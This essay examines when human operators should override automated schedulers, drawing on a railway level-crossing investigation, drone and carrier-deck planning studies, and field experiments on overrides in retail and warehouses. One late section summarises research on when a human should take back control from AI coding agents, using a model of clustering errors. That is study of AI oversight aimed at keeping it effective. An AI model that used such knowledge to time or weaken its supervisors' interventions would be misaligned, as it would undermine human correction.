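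The lights had to turn red at least 40 seconds before the fastest train arrived. Trains from London reached the crossing just after the station, so the system had two settings for them. With the "non-stopping" setting, the lights turned red when a train was 1,917 metres away, or about 42 seconds at 100 mph. With the "stopping" setting, the signal at the end of the platform stayed red while the train came in. The crossing lights turned red 75 seconds later, and the signal cleared 10 seconds after that. A train that left immediately would reach the crossing about 44 seconds after the lights turned red.

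Some signallers had sensible reasons for using the non-stopping setting for every train from London. The signals near Witham were unusually close together, so a red signal at the platform also slowed the train's approach, and drivers running late sometimes asked for a clear run. Signallers also wanted to avoid sending a train towards a red signal without an apparent reason, in case the driver passed it by mistake. But for a stopping train, this setting turned the crossing lights red before the train reached the station.

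| Train and method | Time from red lights to train |
|---|---|
| Non-stopping train, non-stopping setting | About 40 seconds |
| Stopping train, stopping setting, signaller sets the route in advance | About 44 seconds |
| Stopping train, ARS sets the route | At least 1.5 minutes |
| Stopping train, non-stopping setting | At least 3.5 minutes |

RAIB found no evidence that anyone had trained or briefed the signallers on the stopping setting between 1996 and the accident, or that local managers knew of any safety implications for the crossing. Bickell goes further and says the signallers were unaware of the setting's effect on warning times. The crossing had no public telephone, so people waiting could not ask why the lights were still red.

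The designer of ARS had programmed it to wait until a stopping train reached the platform before setting the next route, apparently without realising that the interlocking already contained a 75-second delay for the crossing. Because ARS set the route so late, the built-in delay did not apply, and the lights turned red at once. Network Rail's *Motts Lane* (2016), an internal lesson from the company that runs the tracks, says the automatic and manual stopping controls "differed and conflicted". Like the signallers, the designer had understood one part of the system but not how the parts worked together.

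RAIB estimates that before the accident the lights were red about 41 per cent of the time at peak hours, and sometimes stayed red for as long as eight minutes. The day after the accident, Network Rail told signallers to use the correct setting for each train, but the problem with ARS remained. During a two-hour observation that September, investigators saw seven of 56 people cross on red, all during one closure of more than four and a half minutes.

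The connection with the cyclist's death is uncertain. The train that hit him was not due to stop at Witham, so the non-stopping setting was correct for it, and the lights had been red for about 45 seconds. RAIB thinks long waits for other trains may have accustomed him to ignoring the lights. He may also have failed to pick out the train's headlight among the station lights, or misjudged the train's speed.

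RAIB recommended a review of how Network Rail designs ARS where it affects level crossings. According to RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status*, that work was still under way at the end of 2015.

### When partial understanding is enough

The signallers knew why they wanted the non-stopping setting and could see its benefit to the trains, but they also needed to know its effect on a crossing 39 miles from the control centre. An operator can sometimes override a decision sensibly without knowing how the scheduler reached it, but they need a good idea of what the override will do.

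The strongest reason for an override is local knowledge that the scheduler lacks. ARS may give priority to a train that has broken down and hold back others that could move. In one of the videos Balfe analysed, a signaller removed a stuck train from ARS for this reason. In another, the timetable data would have sent a train straight through a section closed for engineering work. Such knowledge justifies an override if it would change the decision. If there is time, the operator should check that the scheduler does lack it. The signaller whose train went in an unexpected direction found that the software had newer information than he did.

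Signallers sometimes have to decide whether to override ARS before they can get an explanation from it. At the average speeds observed, a keyboard query takes 6 seconds and a trackerball intervention takes 8. The total of 14 seconds is longer than the 10-second interval between ARS's calculations, so ARS may set the route before the signaller has finished. Cancelling the route afterwards is harder, because signallers avoid turning a signal red in front of an approaching train.

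An operator facing a deadline is justified in acting without an explanation if waiting is likely to do more harm than a mistaken override. This is easiest to justify when the action is reversible. Holding a train at a platform for 30 seconds gives the signaller time to think, whereas sending it onto a single-track line commits them.

A system's earlier bad decisions can also give operators good reason to override it. Signallers told Balfe that ARS repeatedly made poor choices at particular places, such as letting an empty train enter or leave a depot at the wrong time. Changing the software was expensive, so some of these faults lasted for years. If a fault is likely to recur in the same circumstances, it makes sense to step in early.

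Memory is a poor measure of how often a system fails. A signaller might remember three bad decisions equally well whether they occurred in 10 similar cases, a failure rate of 30 per cent, or in 300, a rate of 1 per cent. Balfe and colleagues cite research in which even small errors that did not affect performance greatly reduced trust. Past failures are also weaker evidence if someone has since corrected the software or if conditions are different.

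Operators may also have different goals from the scheduler. Britain's railways introduced a performance measure that penalises trains arriving at least five minutes late, but Automatic Route Setting (ARS) was older and did not take it into account. Suppose train A is 4 minutes late, train B is on time, and one of them must wait at a junction. Making A wait adds only 2 minutes of delay, but A is then 6 minutes late and will be penalised unless it makes up time. Making B wait adds 3 minutes, but keeps both trains less than five minutes late.

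| Which train waits | Train A's delay | Train B's delay | Total delay | Trains at least 5 minutes late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train A | 6 min | 0 min | 6 min | 1 |
| Train B | 4 min | 3 min | 7 min | 0 |

A scheduler that minimised total delay would make A wait, but a signaller following the performance measure would make B wait. The override is justified if the organisation has adopted the new goal but has not yet updated the software. It is much harder to justify if the signaller prefers one train operator or wants a tidier screen. Even an official goal can have drawbacks, since meeting the target in this example adds a minute of delay overall.

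Responsibility is a weaker reason to override. Most of the people Balfe interviewed felt that they, not ARS, were responsible for running the trains. That is a good reason to monitor the software and investigate doubtful decisions, but it justifies an override only when the operator also has evidence that the scheduler's choice is worse than their own. Responsibility can also discourage intervention. One signaller preferred not to stop a bad decision because he would get the blame for the delay.

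### When even the designers cannot state the rule

ARS is hard to predict, but a programmer can inspect its rules and weightings. The designers of a learned scheduler can describe its training data and goal, but they may have no comparable rules to inspect and may be unable to say why it chose vehicle 9 over vehicle 5. The ARS studies did not test such a system, so applying their findings to one is an extrapolation.

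The difference between a rule-based scheduler and a learned one might be small for an operator on a normal day. Most of the signallers could not state ARS's rule for resolving conflicts and relied on experience instead. The difference would matter more after a failure. At Witham, investigators traced part of the problem to a specific programming rule and could say how ARS should have worked. With a learned scheduler, engineers might have to retrain the model and test whether it behaves better, without finding a faulty rule.

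Retraining could also make an operator's experience out of date. Suppose an operator has seen the scheduler handle 60 similar conflicts without a bad decision. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^60, where p is the failure rate. That chance is still 5 per cent when p is about 4.9 per cent, so the true failure rate could be one in 25. Retraining weakens this evidence, because the new model may behave differently in those situations. Operators would need to know when the model had changed and how it had performed in tests of the conditions they face.

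Local knowledge, such as a lane closure missing from the data, could still justify an override, whether or not anyone could explain the model. A difference between the operator's goals and the model's would be harder to detect, because the model could learn unstated goals from its training data. A model trained to imitate the signallers who controlled Witham might have learned to use the non-stopping setting for every train. If the data did not include people waiting at the crossing, this behaviour would pass a test of how well the model matched the signallers.

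A learned scheduler could still be predictable if it showed its next decision early enough. Balfe thought that displaying ARS's planned actions would be the best way to help signallers predict it. If a scheduler showed each decision 60 seconds ahead and then kept to it, the operator would have time to compare the decision with their own plan, even if nobody could explain the decision. However, as with a frozen landing order, the software could not change a decision it had already shown in response to later information.

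## Whether overrides improve the result

An operator who has a full minute to compare the scheduler's next decision with their own plan may still choose the worse of the two. Overrides improve a schedule only if the errors they correct matter more than the good decisions they spoil. For each decision, the expected gain from having a supervisor is

expected gain = e × c × G − (1 − e) × w × C

where e is the scheduler's error rate, c is the share of errors the supervisor catches, G is the gain from correcting one, w is the share of correct decisions the supervisor wrongly overrides, and C is the cost of each wrong override.

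Suppose a supervisor catches 60 per cent of errors and wrongly overrides 5 per cent of correct decisions. Correcting an error saves 100 minutes of delay across the schedule, and a wrong override adds 20. If the scheduler's error rate is 2 per cent, 1,000 decisions include 20 errors. The supervisor catches 12 of them, which saves 1,200 minutes, but also overrides 49 of the 980 correct decisions, which adds 980 minutes. The net saving is 220 minutes, or 0.22 minutes per decision.

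If engineers then halve the error rate to 1 per cent, the same supervisor saves 600 minutes but loses 990, a net loss of 0.39 minutes per decision. The supervisor is equally skilled, but has half as many errors to catch and slightly more good decisions to make worse. With these figures, supervision becomes harmful once the error rate falls below about 1.6 per cent.

| Scheduler's error rate | Gain per decision, 5% wrong overrides | Gain per decision, 1% wrong overrides |
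|---|---|---|
| 5% | +2.05 | +2.81 |
| 2% | +0.22 | +1.00 |
| 1% | −0.39 | +0.40 |
| 0.5% | −0.70 | +0.10 |

An override breaks even when its chance of being right is C / (G + C), where G is the gain from a right override and C is the loss from a wrong one. Here that is 20/120, or one in six, so the supervisor doesn't have to be right most of the time. When the scheduler's error rate is 2 per cent, 12 of the supervisor's 61 overrides are right, or about one in five. At 1 per cent, about one in nine is right, which is below break-even, but the supervisor can stay useful by becoming more selective.

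Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a more general version of this calculation to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It uses the rates of misses and false alarms for both, the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions, and how often failures occur. The simpler formula leaves out the supervisor's pay and assumes that the catch rate stays the same as errors become rarer, but people who seldom see errors may catch a smaller share of them. If the catch rate fell to 40 per cent, the supervisor would do harm even at a 2 per cent error rate.

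The value of correcting an error matters at least as much. If it were 1,000 minutes instead of 100, the supervisor would gain about 5 minutes per decision at a 1 per cent error rate, despite the wrong overrides.

Control rooms can rarely tell from their own records whether an override improved the result, because once a supervisor has blocked a decision, nobody sees what it would have led to. In a simulation, researchers can run the same mission with and without the supervisor's changes.

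### The drone-scheduling experiments

Cummings, How and colleagues made that comparison at MIT in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (2011). Each of 31 participants supervised three simulated aircraft and a boat on the same kind of search, tracking and attack mission as in the drone studies described earlier. The planner closely resembled the one to which Clare and colleagues later added adjustable priorities, and participants had to approve each new plan.

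The planner could produce a new plan about every 10 seconds, but the researchers held most of these back. A flashing button and a sound prompted participants to review a plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. After about half an hour of training, each participant completed three ten-minute missions, one at each interval.

Only nine of the 31 reviewed plans when prompted, as instructed. The others largely ignored the prompts or followed them only some of the time. The nine changed about a third of the plans, using a screen for "what if" questions. They could drag a task into the plan, and the planner either rebuilt the schedule around it or returned the task if it did not fit, so they never had to work out by hand which vehicle should go.

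For comparison, one person played an obedient operator in 27 missions, nine at each interval, and accepted every plan, usually within half a second.

| Measure | The nine compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with reviews every 30 or 45 seconds; no significant difference at 120 seconds |
| Targets found | Over 20% more at every interval, and up to 50% more |
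| Time for which targets were tracked | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference (p = 0.974) |

The pattern fits the planner's limits. It planned search paths only four points ahead, because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of points. If a vehicle had four choices at each point, there would be 256 paths over four points and 65,536 over eight. A person looking at the map could see that a distant corner was still unsearched and send a vehicle there.

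Tracking depended on quick, precise calculation, and the planner already kept track of targets 79 to 99 per cent of the time, which left little to improve. Once the operator had identified a target and approved the attack, destroying it mostly meant following rules.

At 120 seconds, the nine and the obedient operator did not differ in area searched. The obedient operator's vehicles searched more as reviews became less frequent, probably because they searched when they had no other task and received new tasks only after a review. The nine did not search significantly more at 120 seconds than at 45. Some of their advantage at the shorter intervals may therefore have come from compensating for a review rate that suited the planner badly.

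The comparison has two larger problems. The first is that it leaves out 22 of the 31 participants. The researchers identified the nine it keeps by their behaviour, but they explain the exclusion by saying that the nine performed significantly better than the rest. If the nine found 50 per cent more targets than the obedient operator and the 22 found 20 per cent fewer, the average for all 31 would show almost no gain. The 20 per cent figure is hypothetical, but an organisation that assigns 31 people to a control room gets their average performance.

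Some of the 22 may well have done harm. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) found that operators who ignored the prompts and forced rapid replanning increased their own workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. Poor performance was also associated with negative attitudes towards drones.

The other problem is that the obedient operator never added a search task. The nine changed the planner's proposals and could also give it new places to search, so the experiment can't show how much each of these contributed. A third operator who accepted every plan but added search tasks would have separated the effects. The result is good evidence that human input can improve a search, but weaker evidence that overruling a proposed plan does.

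Workload does not explain the results for the nine people, who were busy 44 per cent of the time, well below the 70 per cent at which earlier studies found worse performance. But the planner looked only a short way ahead because of the limits of computers at the time. A planner that looked further ahead, or a simple rule that sent idle vehicles to the largest unsearched area, might now find some of the same targets. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the comparison with a current planner.

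### Changing the review rate and the operator's trust

People who ignore prompts might naturally be allowed to choose how often the prompts appear. Maere and Clare (2010) tried this with the same kind of mission in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*. Most operators changed the rate, and they favoured particular intervals whatever rate they started with. More frequent replanning led to more destroyed targets but poorer tracking.

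Operators who could choose a comfortable review rate could therefore also change the balance between the mission's goals, perhaps without intending to. An operator who likes frequent reviews would do well if the organisation's priority is destroying targets, but badly if it is tracking them. The starting rate also affected performance, so a designer can't leave the choice of rate entirely to the operator.

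Another follow-up tried to change how much operators trusted the planner, which was deliberately imperfect. In *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015) gave one group of operators favourable comments from earlier participants to read during training. A second group read unfavourable comments, such as "I did not always understand decisions made by the automated scheduler", and a third read none. The study had 48 participants, according to The Psychologist's *In search of the optimum level of trust between human and machine* (2015).

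The comments changed people's trust, but performance did not differ significantly between the three groups overall. Among people who often played computer games, however, those who had read the unfavourable comments performed 10 per cent better than those who had read the favourable ones. They trusted the planner less at first and did more to correct it. In the 2010 analysis, gamers had worked with the planner more readily and performed better, so a habit of going along with software can help or hurt performance, depending on how good the software's plans are.

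An effect that appears in only one subgroup is often a coincidence. According to *The Psychologist*, the researchers found this one when they examined their participants more closely, which would make it fairly weak evidence. But Clare (2013), in *Modeling real-time human-automation collaborative scheduling of unmanned vehicles*, presents the experiment as a test of a computer model of trust, workload and performance, and reports that the model accurately predicted the effect of priming. The result would be considerably stronger if the model had predicted in advance that the effect would appear specifically in gamers.

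Even then, this would not show that operators should generally trust schedulers less. Extra scepticism helps when researchers have deliberately made the planner imperfect, but it may do harm with a better planner.

### Experts' rules against an optimiser

Experienced people might improve a schedule more than students do. In *Comparing the Performance of Expert User Heuristics and an Integer Linear Program*, Ryan, Banerjee and colleagues tested this with the aircraft carrier deck planner discussed earlier. They interviewed naval personnel and collected nine rules of thumb that deck supervisors use to replan, including changing as little as possible, sharing the work evenly among the catapults, and landing aircraft in true emergencies first.

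The optimiser they compared with these rules minimised the total completion time of all tasks, with each aircraft weighted by its priority. It stopped after about half a second if it had found a workable plan. By its own formula, its plans were within about 2 per cent of the best possible.

One operator made the new plans, either applying the rules by hand or using the optimiser. The researchers ran each method 30 times in each of three simulated emergencies. The rules did better on 11 of 17 measures and the optimiser on three, with no significant difference on the other three. The differences in total time were small.

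| Emergency | Total time, experts' rules | Total time, optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| A catapult fails while 20 aircraft are launching | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Two of 20 returning aircraft develop leaks | 55.5 min | 54.4 min |
| An aircraft leaks fuel while 18 are returning and two must launch | 45.9 min | 47.2 min |

Since the optimiser came close to the best score on its own formula, its losses must have come mostly from factors the formula left out. In the last emergency, it changed almost every aircraft's place in the landing order. Each change caused a small delay that was missing from its model, and together they cancelled the benefit of the new order. The experts' rule of changing as little as possible avoided these delays, although nobody had ever calculated them. In the catapult failure, the optimiser used average crew arrival times instead of tracking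 where crew members were, and its plans kept each of them working about a minute longer.

The experts' rules were also more cautious. When two aircraft had leaks, the rules moved the one losing fuel forward by 11 places in the landing order, while the optimiser moved it by one. The rules also put the aircraft with a hydraulic fault near the end, because a bad landing could close the landing strip for half an hour or more, a risk the optimiser's formula did not include. The optimiser's schedule finished 1.1 minutes sooner. If that delay were the only drawback of the extra caution, the caution would be worthwhile when it avoided a 30-minute closure with a probability above 1.1/30, or about 4 per cent.

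The score of 11 to 3 probably exaggerates the advantage, because several measures, such as the active time of aircraft and of crew, overlap. The Navy keeps little data on deck operations, so the researchers had to choose the measures themselves and could not formally validate the simulation, though naval staff reviewed it.

This study compared two ways of making a plan, and nobody overrode either one. It therefore did not test whether an expert's corrections improve an optimiser's plan. Any rule clear enough for a researcher to write down is probably clear enough to program, and Ryan and colleagues suggest adding the experts' rules to the optimiser as constraints or alternative objectives. The experts would then contribute most of their knowledge before the emergency, and the supervisor would need to override the optimiser less often during it.

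### Field evidence from lower-stakes work

No field experiment appears to have measured whether overrides improve the schedules of trains, ships or port vehicles. Companies have run field experiments on overrides in shops, warehouses and online retail, where a bad decision usually wastes money or a few minutes. People there often have hours to decide, so these studies are better evidence about human judgment than about intervening under pressure.

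The average effect of overrides in these studies is often negative. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied a seller of replacement car parts that let its merchants override a stocking tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent overall, but increased it for products whose sales were still growing. Profitability fell for mature and declining products. Merchants may know something about a new product that its short sales record does not yet show. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) suggests letting buyers choose which products to stock and having the algorithm divide the stock among stores.

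*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a large experiment at a spare-parts chain. Merchants could change the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm, but the algorithm still calculated how much to stock. Profitability rose by an average of 4.92 per cent compared with full automation.

The same distinction applies to the lane closure in the two-crane example. A supervisor who forces vehicle 1 to go to crane A replaces the scheduler's output, which makes the schedule worse if the detour is short. A supervisor who enters the new journey time corrects the scheduler's input. The scheduler then swaps the vehicles if the detour takes 9 minutes and keeps the original assignment if it takes 4. The two retail experiments differ in other ways too, so they don't prove that correcting inputs is better. But there is good reason to expect it, because the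 supervisor supplies the missing fact and the software still calculates the assignment.

Sometimes a person can contribute only a rough estimate. *Managerial Insight and “Optimal” Algorithms* proposes a method, called FIND, that uses a manager's earlier forecasts to turn a single estimate of demand into a range of outcomes with probabilities, so the algorithm can allow for the estimate's uncertainty. A port could treat technicians' repair estimates similarly. If repairs expected to take 10 minutes had usually taken 10 to 25, the scheduler could plan for that range.

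*Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports that warehouse packers at the Chinese company Alibaba departed from the software's instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages. Some of these changes reflected better information, but overall they increased packing time. The researchers then adjusted the algorithm to anticipate such departures. Among packages for which a change was likely, the share that workers changed fell from 30.1 to 24.5 per cent, and average packing time fell by 4.5 per cent. Scheduling software could likewise learn which assignments operators usually reject and propose ones they will carry out, even if the resulting plan scores slightly worse.

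The closest comparison to overriding an automated schedule comes from medicine. *Discretionary Task Ordering* analysed 2.4 million radiological diagnoses by doctors who could depart from the order the system gave their cases. They tended to group similar cases and to start with those they expected to be quick. This reordering reduced productivity, though less so as doctors gained experience. Health Imaging reported that keeping to the listed order would have saved 2,494 hours a year. It also cited a blogger's suggestion that people overlook the time it takes to choose the next task. The study measured productivity, so it does not show whether the doctors' order was better for urgent patients.

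*The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) describes store managers who also overrode the timing of orders, postponing them when the system recommended ordering and rushing to order when it did not. Frequently overriding a system that is usually right limits the share of overrides that can be right. If a manager overrode 80 of every 100 recommendations from a system that was right 90 per cent of the time, at most 10 of those 80 overrides, or one in eight, could correct an error. That is too few to break even with the costs in the first example.

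Software sets most prices at the online fashion retailer Zalando, and managers can override them. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran two field experiments there to measure how these overrides affected commercial performance. A company with enough results of this kind could train a model to predict which overrides will do harm, then block only those.

Blocking overrides that a model predicts will cause delay would be risky in a live schedule. If the model relies on the scheduler's own data, and those data show a closed lane as open, it would predict that a vehicle swap adds 3 minutes when the swap actually saves 4. The override would then be blocked because the data omit the closure that made it necessary. A warning that asked the supervisor to confirm the lane closure would be safer.

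Staffing decisions are more like port scheduling, since moving workers to one task leaves fewer for another. BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* cites a Business Insider report that Amazon warehouse managers often overrode recommended staffing levels because they feared being short-staffed. The overrides also appeared to make the system harder to improve. If a manager always adds two workers, the company can't tell whether the recommended number would have been enough.

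*Human-Computer Interactions in Demand Forecasting and Labor Scheduling Decisions* (Kwon, Raman and Tamayo, 2024) uses five years of records from more than 500 grocery stores to examine whether managers should be able to override scheduling software. Such records cover far more decisions than a laboratory study, but they are hard to interpret. Managers may override the software mainly on days when they expect trouble, and those days would probably go worse whatever they did. Comparing them with ordinary days could then make helpful overrides look harmful.

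### Whether routine decisions need supervision

These results make a fairly strong case against human review of routine decisions. The scheduler is right about most of them, each error does little harm, and people change good decisions about as readily as bad ones. If the scheduler's error rate is 0.5 per cent and the other figures are those in the first example, a supervisor who wrongly overrides more than 1.5 per cent of correct decisions makes the schedule worse. The Alibaba packers changed nearly four times that share of their instructions, though some of those changes were improvements.

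Supporters of human review can reply that people don't override at random. In a study reported in FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, managers were more likely to override stocking recommendations for parts with volatile demand, and these overrides improved the decisions. *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023) uses a retail field experiment to set out when human intervention is most likely to improve a prediction.

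However, the managers in the FM magazine report were not very selective. Their odds of overriding were 5.71 per cent higher for volatile parts than for stable ones. If they overrode 20 per cent of recommendations for stable parts, they would override about 20.9 per cent for volatile ones. The study is better evidence that people can add value in uncertain conditions than that they override mainly in those conditions.

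A second reply is that people can catch absurd errors at a glance. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, mentions a textbook that pricing software listed for $23 million, and thousands of products priced at £0.01, an error that cost many small vendors up to £100,000. Any shop assistant would have questioned those prices, but a simple limit in the software would also have stopped them, even at night. Human review is more valuable for errors that the software would not flag, such as sending a vehicle down a closed lane.

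A better argument for human supervision is that it can prevent rare disasters. Suppose one automated decision in 10,000 causes harm equivalent to 50,000 minutes of delay, an average of 5 minutes per decision. If a supervisor overrides 5 per cent of correct decisions and this adds about 1 minute of delay per decision, catching one disaster in five would make up for it. The argument is much weaker where a separate system already prevents the disaster, as the interlocking does on a railway. It also depends on the supervisor noticing the harmful decision after approving thousands of good ones.

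As Bainbridge argued, removing people from routine work would also leave them with less practice for handling exceptions. That is a reason to give operators regular practice, in a simulator or during quiet periods, but a poor reason to have them approve every assignment, because approving decisions is not the same as making them.

The case against human review is therefore strong for individual decisions that really are routine. It is much weaker against having a person watch for signs that conditions are no longer routine, such as a closed lane, doubtful data or a changed goal. For that task, the scheduler's error rate over the next half-hour matters more than its average error rate.

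### When to take back control

In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (November 2026), Yan, Roze and colleagues treat override as a problem of timing. They model AI agents that carry out long tasks such as writing software, but the question is the same for a scheduler. A person can do the work with AI assistance, which is more reliable but costs more, or leave the AI to work alone. They use the model to find the best times to switch between the two and the best amount of checking.

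It assumes that errors cluster. An agent that misreads a test may edit the wrong file, and the confusing result then leads to another mistake. The model represents this with a Hawkes process, in which each incident temporarily raises the rate of further incidents:

current rate = normal rate + contributions from past incidents, which shrink with time

Suppose the normal rate is 0.5 incidents an hour, and each incident raises the rate by 1 an hour, an increase that halves every 30 minutes. If one incident happened 30 minutes ago and another has just happened, the current rate is 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2 an hour, four times the normal rate. After two more hours without an incident, it falls to about 0.6.

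Yan and colleagues tested whether this memory helps predict errors, using two sets of records. The first covered 163 sessions of coding agents. They set aside 78 of these sessions, containing 52 incidents, for the test. The second covered 950 runs of agents on multi-step tasks. In both sets, a model with a memory of past incidents predicted new ones better than a similar model without it. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory, and the incident labels in the coding data are provisional.

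They then trained software to decide when to switch in a simulated project. The score rose with the quality of the project and fell with human work, checking, switching and instability.

| Who is in control | Starting with the AI | Starting with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Software decides, using incident history | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Software decides, without timed incident history | −95.0 | −97.2 |
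| AI throughout | −98.1 | – |
| Person throughout | – | −96.0 |

Switching control between the human and the automated system, using a timed memory of incidents, worked better than leaving either in control throughout. When the project started under human control, switching without that memory did worse than never switching, so being able to hand over control does not in itself improve the result.

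The right amount of human control depended heavily on the assumptions. When the project started with the AI in control, the person had control for 0.9 per cent of the time if incidents raised later risk by half the standard amount, 46.4 per cent at the standard amount and 73.6 per cent at 1.5 times that amount. Raising the fixed cost of human work from 75 to 125 per cent of its standard value cut the person's share of the time in control from 76.0 to 13.7 per cent. Higher switching costs made both the person and the AI keep control for longer once they had it.

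These percentages are not recommendations for any real control room. The simulation assumes that checking makes further incidents less likely and that the supervisor learns of each incident promptly. Delayed detection would let incidents build up before anyone took over, a case Yan and colleagues leave to later work. The model also changes how likely a switch is, not exactly when it happens, so it does not cover emergencies that need an immediate override.

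The expected-gain formula shows why the clustering of errors matters to a supervisor. Suppose a scheduler's average error rate is 1 per cent, but the rate is 0.5 per cent for nine-tenths of its decisions and 5.5 per cent for the rest. The supervisor from the first example, who loses 0.39 minutes per decision by supervising all the time, would gain about 2.4 minutes per decision by supervising only when the error rate is high.

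Taking control during a short bad period may still not reduce total delay. If taking control and handing it back each added 20 minutes of delay, intervening in a bad period of 50 decisions would save about 118 minutes and add 40, a net saving of 78. Intervening in a period of ten decisions would save only 24 minutes and add the same 40. If the supervisor took 20 decisions to notice the longer period, the net saving would fall to about 31 minutes.

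A scheduler's errors may also cluster for a different reason from an AI agent's. When a lane closure is missing from the data, several vehicles go the wrong way, even if none of the errors causes another. The risk stays high until someone enters the closure, however long ago the last incident was. A supervisor who followed the fading memory alone could hand back control while the closure is still missing, or keep control long after it has been entered. It would be better to treat a run of incidents as a reason to look for a common cause, and to hand back control once the scheduler has the correct information.

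## Who has the authority and the duty to intervene

A person can take back control from a scheduler only if the organisation allows it and everyone in the room knows this. Gaube and colleagues count authority as one part of an overseer's capability to act, alongside skill, willingness, situation awareness and coordination with colleagues. An organisation can grant authority with one line in a manual, but that authority may be worthless without the other four.

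### What to settle before a shift

Suppose a port controller sees two automated vehicles stop unusually close together, which could mean a sensor fault across the whole fleet. She can hold the two vehicles, close their lane or stop all automated traffic. If she has to phone a manager for permission to stop it all, the call uses up some of the time she has to intervene, and the manager knows less about the situation than she does.

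In Gaube and colleagues' worked example for air traffic control, controllers may immediately override or ignore the software's recommendations in their own sector. Controllers and their supervisors may also disable a malfunctioning system, redistribute the work and call in technical staff. The example lists unclear responsibilities between controller and supervisor as one way for oversight to fail. Gaube and colleagues found a similar weakness when they applied their template to hiring software. Two people had a formal duty to oversee it, so each could assume that the other was checking.

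A port could settle the main powers in advance with a list like this invented one:

| Action | Who may decide | Who answers for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a vehicle or reject an assignment | Any controller | The terminal |
| Close a lane | The controller for that area | The terminal |
| Stop all automated traffic | Any controller, without asking | The terminal |
| Restart after a full stop | The shift manager, once a technician agrees | The shift manager |

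Stopping requires less authority here than restarting, because a needless stop only reduces the number of crane moves, while a restart with a technician still in the lane could kill the technician.

For each override, the port should also record the scheduler's proposal, the information the controller had, the action they took and the time the override ended. Without a record of the information the controller had, reviewers will judge the decision by what they learned afterwards. Reviewers should also check a random sample of the proposals that controllers accepted. If they review only overrides, controllers will have to explain every intervention but never have to explain letting a bad assignment through.

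### When people avoid using their authority

Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can undermine oversight by rewarding people for accepting the software's output quickly. Targets can also penalise controllers too heavily for ordering a stop. Suppose a full stop loses the terminal 60 crane moves, and an accident would do as much harm as losing 6,000. The terminal gains from stopping whenever the chance of an accident is above 60/6,000, or 1 per cent. But if all 60 lost moves go on the controller's record, while blame for an accident would be spread so widely that her share feels like only 600 moves, she gains from stopping only when the chance is above 10 per cent. At a 5 per cent risk she lets the traffic run, although the expected harm is 300 moves and a stop would lose 60.

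The railway signaller who let a bad decision stand because he would be blamed for the delay was in a similar position. Conversely, a controller who is held responsible for every accident but never for delay has good reason to stop the terminal at the slightest doubt.

One remedy is to record the delay from a safety stop under a separate heading that does not count towards anyone's target. Managers would still review the stop, but they would ask whether it was reasonable given what the controller knew. If most stops prove unnecessary, the cause may as easily be a poor alarm or a missing camera as poor judgment. I expect the first few reviews to influence controllers more than the written policy, since they will hear how managers treated the colleague who stopped the port.

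### Blame for systems that operators barely control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), which Gaube and colleagues cite, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that fear of blame can be well founded. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can likewise absorb the moral and legal responsibility for its failure, even if that operator had little control, which protects the technology and its makers.

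Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France flight 447. At Three Mile Island, a control room light showed that the system had sent a valve the signal to close. Operators took it to mean that the valve was closed, but it was stuck open.

Her cases are famous accidents, so they show that blame can fall this way but not how often it does. Some investigations look beyond the operator's actions. At Witham, for example, investigators traced the long warning times at the level crossing to training and software design as well as to the signallers' choices.

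Another objection is that operators sometimes have real control and neglect it. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge the company. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the driver's inattention, but also criticised Uber's weak supervision of its drivers and its failure to guard against complacency. The case supports Elish on who is held responsible for a failure, but the driver was not blameless.

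A sensible response is to match responsibility to control. Liu and Xu describe two conditions that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven adapted from work on moral responsibility. The process that produces an action must respond to reasons for and against it, and the person must own that process. A controller who has five seconds to act and cannot see the lane can hardly respond to reasons. Liu and Xu add that a design that stops human decisions from taking effect defeats the purpose of human control.

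After an incident, reviewers could ask whether the controller had the information, the time, the authority and a workable way to intervene. If any of these was missing, they should examine the role of whoever decided on the screen, the staffing or the rules. They could still blame a controller who had all four and ignored the problem.

### What a control room can fix

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. People in the real-time layer correct individual decisions as they happen. Those in the systemic layer look for patterns and change the software, the task or the organisation. Those in the compliance layer enforce regulations and contracts. The examples below apply these layers to problems from earlier sections.

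| Problem | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed lane is missing from the map | Enter the closure | Link the closure records to the scheduler | Check that the link works |
| Crossing lights stay red too long | Use the right setting for each train | Correct the route-setting software | Require a review of similar crossings |
| A power cut causes a surge of requests | Call in help and group the requests | Change the staffing or the vehicles' behaviour | Demand evidence that the fleet can cope |

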